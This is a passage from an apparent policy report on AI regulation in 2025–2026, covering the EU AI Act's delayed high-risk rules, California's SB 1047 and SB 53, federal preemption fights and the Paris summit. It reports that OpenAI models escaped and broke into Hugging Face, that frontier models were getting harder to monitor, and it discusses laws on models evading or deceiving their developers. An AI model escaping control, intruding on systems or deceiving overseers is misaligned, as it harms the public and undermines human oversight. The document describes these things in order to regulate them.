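While the code was taking effect, the rules on high-risk uses were running late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone them. By then European leaders were talking more about investment than about risk, as they had at the Paris summit that February. The Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May 2026, and the law came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

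| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, exams and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
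| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

The Parliament and the Council added the two bans themselves. One covers realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to systems made to produce such material, and to more general systems if the developer could have foreseen this use and did not take reasonable measures to prevent it.

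The main argument for the delay was that companies could not have complied in time. The law firm Cooley explains that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to judge whether their systems were accurate or secure enough. Many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without those authorities, nobody could accredit the independent firms that check some high-risk products, the head of those firms' trade association told Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

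Consumer groups called the plan deregulation. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, said it would benefit big technology companies almost exclusively. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing. Francine Cunningham, public affairs director at the law firm Bird & Bird, pointed out that the Commission had skipped its usual impact assessments and was rewriting laws that had barely begun to apply.

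Some delay was reasonable, since companies can't meet standards that don't exist yet. But European governments were partly to blame for being unprepared, and a legislature that postpones a rule because officials are late gives them less reason to hurry next time. The Commission's original plan would have weakened that incentive further, because it tied the start of the duties to the Commission's own later decision that the standards were ready. The Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates instead.

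The delay will also have effects long after 2027. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a single unit sold before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. So the Omnibus gave companies another 16 months to launch systems that may never have to comply. A person refused a loan in 2030 may get no help from these rules because the bank's software first went on sale in 2027. Systems used by public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

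Hardly any of this concerned the most capable models. The technology lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated" compute threshold for systemic risk. The final law kept the threshold and gave the AI Office more work and clearer powers, including sole oversight of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

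Legislators also restored several protections that the Commission had wanted to weaken. The Commission had proposed to exempt companies from registering a system in a public database if they decided for themselves that it was not high-risk. The Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register, in a simpler form. They also kept a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias, and a weaker version of the duty to train staff in using AI.

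Trump had ended Biden's reporting rule with one signature, on an order that revoked 78 executive actions. Ending the European duties on frontier models would require a proposal from the Commission, a majority vote in the Parliament, and the agreement of a large majority of national governments. Political pressure set back the Act's timetable but left its structure in place. This was not a very severe test, though, because the Commission never proposed repealing the rules on frontier models, and most of the companies they cover had already signed the code.

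Karnofsky had worried that governments find it hard to get rid of rules that no longer make sense, and the Omnibus partly supports this. It took eight months to postpone duties that few people thought companies could meet on time. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's negotiators, nonetheless said the deal showed that "politics can move just as quickly as technology", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. But slowness also protects rules that a planner would want to keep. Because a European statute is harder to undo than an American order, a planner in 2022 might reasonably have feared a bad statute more than a bad order, and should have put more effort into getting the statute right.

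### Enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office can demand documents, access and test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

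The British institute has none of these powers, but it has roughly 100 staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

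The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked some leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

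By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. No government could have required companies to answer such questions in 2022.

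In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, two other groups, Stuart Russell and two members of the Parliament urged European leaders to go further. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with its own tests and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, such as how much computation a company had used.

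The Act's definitions leave a larger gap by excluding models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The AI Office can demand access to a model on sale in Europe, but it may have much less power over one that a company keeps in its own laboratory in California. Such a model could be the most capable in the world, and it could escape before anyone tries to sell it.

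## The veto of California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislators tried to regulate models inside the laboratory two years before the EU gained its enforcement powers. In August 2024 they passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have imposed duties on a company before it started training a model, and further duties before it used or released the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53.

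### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, if that much computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if this took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

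Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

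Before training a covered model, a company had to protect it against theft and be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety plan that explained how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The company had to publish the plan, minus trade secrets and other sensitive details, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

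Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the company had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not use or release the model, a prohibition that Biden's order had not contained.

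The bill would also have required each company to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and to let employees warn the state about dangers without punishment. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

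The attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules. If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. A company that only skipped an audit would not have faced these fines, though a court could have ordered it to comply. The bill required reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, so a company that took proper precautions would not automatically have been liable for a disaster.

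### Supporters, opponents and polls

The state Senate first passed the bill 32–1, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies warning of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction. After amendments, the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

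Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported SB 1047, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. Elon Musk also backed the bill. Wiener argued that governments usually wait until a technology has done harm and only then worry about it. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The center's lobbying arm was one of three groups that sponsored the bill. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, less than nine months after the center published its one-sentence statement on extinction. So at least some people in the field turned their worries into a detailed bill while politicians were interested.

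Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). OpenAI, one of the opponents, argued that Congress should make such rules, not the states. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global centre of the industry.

Developers of open models had a more specific complaint. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, but the bill would still have required it to take reasonable care over some modified copies. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the company controlled, so open release would have remained legal. But companies would have had to consider what strangers might do to their models, and some might have decided not to publish them. That would have hurt researchers and small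 companies that build on open models. This harm would have been hard to avoid, because safeguards do little good if anyone can remove them.

Each side had polling that supported its position. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found 59% of Californians in favour of the bill in July 2024 and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. The institute told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make companies liable if they caused a catastrophe without taking precautions. The chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats. This was misleading, since a small start-up cannot spend $100 million training one model.

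Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were reacting to the polls' descriptions of it. The polls show that Californians liked the idea of safety tests and disliked fining start-ups. They are weak evidence of how many would have thought less of Newsom for a veto.

### The governor's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that states should stay out of AI regulation. But he said SB 1047 was the wrong approach and gave three main reasons.

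Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said it could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill's text supports this objection. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the threshold for computing operations used in training every year, but it could not have removed the $100 million minimum training cost. A model trained on DNA sequences for less than that would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. SB 1047 also lacked the lower computing threshold that Biden's executive order set for such models.

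This was a reason to add a clause on biological models, though, not to leave the large ones unregulated. Newsom also worried in the same paragraph that the bill would hold back innovation, but a law covering many more developers would presumably hold it back more. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

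Newsom's second objection was that the bill took no account of how people would use a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had argued much the same in Brussels a year earlier. The bill did apply to a model however customers used it, but its duties fell on the developer rather than on customers, and they concerned only critical harms.

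Newsom also wanted evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology. The evidence in 2024 was thin, but the bill allowed for this by having officials update the thresholds, audit rules and guidance every year. He praised the US AI Safety Institute's work as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted, but the bill already required California's guidance to be consistent with the institute's.

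Newsom vetoed the bill five weeks before a presidential election, and he assumed that federal politics would stay roughly as it was. His reliance on the institute became outdated the next year, when the Trump administration renamed it and changed its role.

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, which may help explain his decision. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same statistic in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto had set back AI safety everywhere. The message does not mention lobbying or open models, although open models were the subject of one of the better arguments against the bill.

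Overriding a veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short of the 54 needed in the Assembly, and the legislature did not override Newsom's veto.

### What survived in SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would help the state design workable rules. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, which appeared in June 2025. Anthropic endorsed the new bill outright. The Senate gave its final approval by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). That was almost the same margin as for SB 1047, so support in the legislature had hardly changed, but this time Newsom signed the bill.

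The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops most of the requirements that would have changed what companies do.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million a year |
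| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Compulsory, before training | Compulsory and public; the company must follow it |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
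| Protection for whistleblowers | All employees, including contractors who work on safety | Mainly employees responsible for safety |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Fines | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 apply at least as well to SB 53. Like SB 1047, the new law exempts small, specialised models and does not account for what customers do with a model. The main difference is that SB 53 lets the state demand less of companies. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that earlier proposals included a "kill switch" and outside audits. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any.

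The penalties are also small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the smallest to which the main duties apply. The EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much.

SB 53 is still useful. It requires large developers that train frontier models to publish safety frameworks, and they can be sued for ignoring them. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish such frameworks, but several never did. The law also covers unreleased models, which the EU Act largely leaves alone. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", the danger that worried Karnofsky and his colleagues in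 2022.

SB 53's reporting rule is narrower than the one in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required companies to report any unrequested model behaviour that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone, though a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring must also be reported if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI models that infiltrated Hugging Face in 2026 are not known to have hurt anyone. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to tell California within 72 hours, but it is not clear that SB 53 required a report.

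New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill in December. The final law resembles SB 53 but is stricter in some ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2026 Illinois's legislature also passed a bill on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

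A 2022 prediction that American politicians would pass no law on catastrophic risk from AI therefore held for almost three years before proving wrong. They had still not passed a law capable of stopping a dangerous release, so a prediction limited to such laws remained correct.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Technology companies have wanted it for years, because following one national rule is cheaper than following fifty state ones. The industry group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of the estimated savings is extra tax revenue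 that CCIA expects if businesses adopt AI faster.

A patchwork of state laws on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes could well burden small companies. The argument is weaker for frontier models, since very few companies train them and the state laws on them have similar requirements.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Still, the vote showed that safety plans could not assume Congress would always do what AI companies wanted.

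That November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would try again through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the idea and complained about "overregulation by the States", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

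Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, noted within days that a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

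But the administration could still pressure legislators. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had written HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also required plans to protect children who use popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent.

On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the White House helped stop it, which is a reasonable reading, though the bill may have failed for other reasons. Fiefia still defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary that June, with 69.5% of the vote.

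Colorado also backed down after xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relied largely on notifying people. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that month, even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state law.

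Karnofsky's advice to governments concerned national policy and did not cover the possibility that a national government could try to stop states from making safety rules. A planner who expected no federal help and worked with state governments instead would have done well in California but could still have failed in Utah.

### Federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI. The leading bill grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its skill at hacking moved her to support the effort.

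The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups immediately opposed this provision. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the preemption.

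The two sponsors split the draft into 11 bills so that different committees could work on them. The part about catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill whose requirements increase with a company's size. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when releasing it. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would have to hire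 a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. Under the bill, the risk is acceptably low if a model's expected benefits outweigh it.

The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The company could appeal, and breaking an order could cost it $10 million a day.

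Two years after Newsom's veto, a Republican was co-sponsoring a federal bill with mandatory audits, a duty to report loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and a power to stop dangerous models. SB 53 had none of these. The bill would also make its procedure for stopping models the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give a written basis for an order and conditions for lifting it. They did not have to do this in June 2026, when they used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. They might still use export controls by citing a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

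In return, states could not impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing this with floor preemption, under which a federal law overrides only weaker state laws. For example, if Congress gave companies seven days to report an incident, that deadline would override California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours.

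Deciding whether a state law with strict audits and low fines was more protective than a federal law with lax audits and high fines would be harder than comparing two deadlines, and would probably fall to the courts. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

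Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. It too would require safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators, and would override some state laws. It differs most in how a model could be stopped. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

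Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's version protects companies better against a mistaken or vindictive official, and the company had recent reasons to want that protection. But an escaped model could do serious damage before a court ruled. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so a lot would depend on how much proof the law required.

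Other members of Congress want to go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote an AI Kill Switch Act, which, like SB 1047, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems.

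### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, struggled to turn their money into victories.

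This is much higher than the 1% or so who had named AI unprompted in Gallup's polls, but the results aren't directly comparable. NBC asked about AI directly and combined it with data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Voters can oppose a data center because of its effect on their electricity bills without having thought about a model escaping human control.

The rest of the evidence is mostly about data centers, and no ballot measure proposed a safety framework or an audit. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% of respondents in the same poll would oppose a new data center in their community. Voters also named the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as bigger concerns. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local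 measures to restrict data centers, of which voters rejected only one.

Hobbhahn had expected voters' other complaints to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda. In 2026 one of those complaints helped elect a Congress that is much more willing to regulate AI companies. Members may now focus on electricity prices, or they may use the support for regulation to pass rules on frontier models as well. House members from both parties have already formed an AI safety caucus.

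Democrats cannot pass such rules alone because they are four votes short of the 60 they would usually need to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so any bill that Trump opposed would need many Republicans. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat, will arrive in January with plans for federal safety standards, independent verification, whistleblower protection and fines.

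## The Paris summit of February 2025

France and India hosted the third summit in the series that Rishi Sunak had started at Bletchley Park. It took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called this one the AI Action Summit.

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three aims: wider access to reliable AI, less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive governance. The organisers gave the programme five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Catastrophic risk had no theme of its own. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers said they wanted to demystify AI and move "from science fiction to reality", which may have been a criticism of the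 Bletchley summit.

Investment got a lot of attention. Just before the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private. He advertised the country's nuclear power to companies that needed electricity for data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Governments, companies and foundations also started Current AI, a $400 million fund for public-interest AI. Investors had only pledged most of this money, but the sums were far larger than anything governments had offered for testing models.

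### What the signatories left out

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, including a model's ability to evade human oversight, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also agreed to have proposals ready for discussion before the summit in France. France and India were among the countries that agreed.

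The Paris *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* mainly covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation, and contains no thresholds. ThePrint counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union, while Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, presumably because some signed late. China signed, as it had at Bletchley.

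The Bletchley signatories had warned of "catastrophic" harm and named problems of control as a possible cause. In Paris the signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. Neither text was binding, so companies' legal duties did not change. But governments had stopped jointly warning of catastrophic harm only 15 months after they began.

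The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January, in time for the summit, as the governments at Seoul had wanted. The report described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is strong may adopt rules that prove useless, while those that wait may have no protection when a danger appears suddenly. The report also said that experts disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI.

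National leaders in Paris made little use of the report. The summit statement's short passage on trust and safety doesn't mention it, although governments had commissioned it. Bengio said afterwards that the summit had missed an opportunity to take the risks seriously.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the declaration, according to Law Gazette, but it had reportedly objected to references to "sustainable and inclusive AI" (The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*). At Bletchley in 2023, under Biden, the United States had promised to work with other countries "in an inclusive manner" (*Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I*, 2025). The word was uncontroversial then, but by 2025 Trump was dismantling diversity programmes across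 the government.

A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the statement but did not sign because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross, repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

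Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the summit statement that the UK government disagreed with. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the decision not to sign.

If both accounts are right, Britain refused to sign because the statement did too little about security, while the United States disliked its politics. Britain's reason fits its decision a few days later to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But a government that finds a non-binding text too weak can usually sign it and ask for more. Britain also had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with a new American president, so it is reasonable to suspect a second motive, though nobody has produced direct evidence of one.

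### Vance's argument

Vice President Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. He said that his subject was "AI opportunity" and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's best, be free of ideological bias and create jobs, and that his government would avoid excessive regulation.

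His case against regulation went roughly as follows:

1. AI could bring a new industrial revolution, comparable to the one that followed the steam engine.
2. It will not happen if regulation deters innovators from taking risks.
3. Regulation also favours large established companies, which can afford to comply and are often the ones asking for it.
4. Authoritarian governments are using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and countries that rely on their technology will lose control of their own information systems.

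He concluded that countries would succeed by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Near the end he conceded that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

The point about established companies is the best of these. Complying with a complicated law costs a small firm a much larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one, and Vance said that some firms simply block European users to avoid the EU's privacy law. But the point applies poorly to rules for frontier models, because only a few large companies can afford to train them. One of them, OpenAI, had also opposed SB 1047.

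Most of Vance's examples had little to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley. He complained about the EU's rules on online content, its privacy law, and an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. He came closest to those dangers when he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. This is a reasonable way to think about misuse, but it doesn't help with misalignment, where the worry is that an AI system will act on its own, whoever owns it.

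The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a defence of "permissionless innovation". On this view, people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and governments should deal with harms as they appear. That works well for most AI products, whose mistakes are small and correctable, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first mistake might kill millions of people.

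### The case for changing the subject

People who disagreed with Vance about almost everything else made a better case for the Paris agenda. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told the summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few", and that the world had to avoid dividing into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Most of the governments in Paris had no frontier developer at home. The Bletchley summit had focused on the risks of models that a few American and Chinese companies were building, and only those companies or their governments could do much about those risks. The other countries could do more about AI's effects on their own schools, hospitals and workers. About twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley, which suggests that many governments preferred this agenda.

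France also feared depending on foreign AI developers. In a note of 7 February, Macron's office called for European companies that could become "international artificial intelligence champions" (Élysée, 2025). Events in 2026 made this goal look prudent, though it could easily be an excuse for subsidies. In June the American government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, and in September it asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. A country with capable developers of its own would have been in a stronger position both times.

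Growth matters too. If AI can speed up medical research, delaying it will lead to deaths, and people who want to slow it down have to take those deaths into account.

The organisers could still have made room for catastrophic risk. With two days, five themes and more than 800 people in preparatory groups, they could have discussed the Seoul thresholds without giving up anything on access or investment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. He said that AI might resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly. Vance had told people to distrust companies like Amodei's, but Bengio, who had nothing to sell, made the same complaint. Amodei's timetable also looks more plausible now than it did then, since OpenAI's president said nineteen months after the summit that a new model might qualify as AGI.

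### Which causes came early enough

People who tried to explain the change usually mentioned Trump's election, the Chinese company DeepSeek, or Europe's worry about its economy. Jess Whittlestone, a policy adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave a similar list in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*: changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition.

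Of recent events, the release of DeepSeek's R1 was the freshest in people's minds. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding, and had weights that anyone could download. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Americans and Europeans both saw reasons to hurry, as many American politicians concluded that China was close behind and many Europeans concluded that a company without an American budget could catch up.

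The order of events rules out some of the simpler explanations for the agenda.

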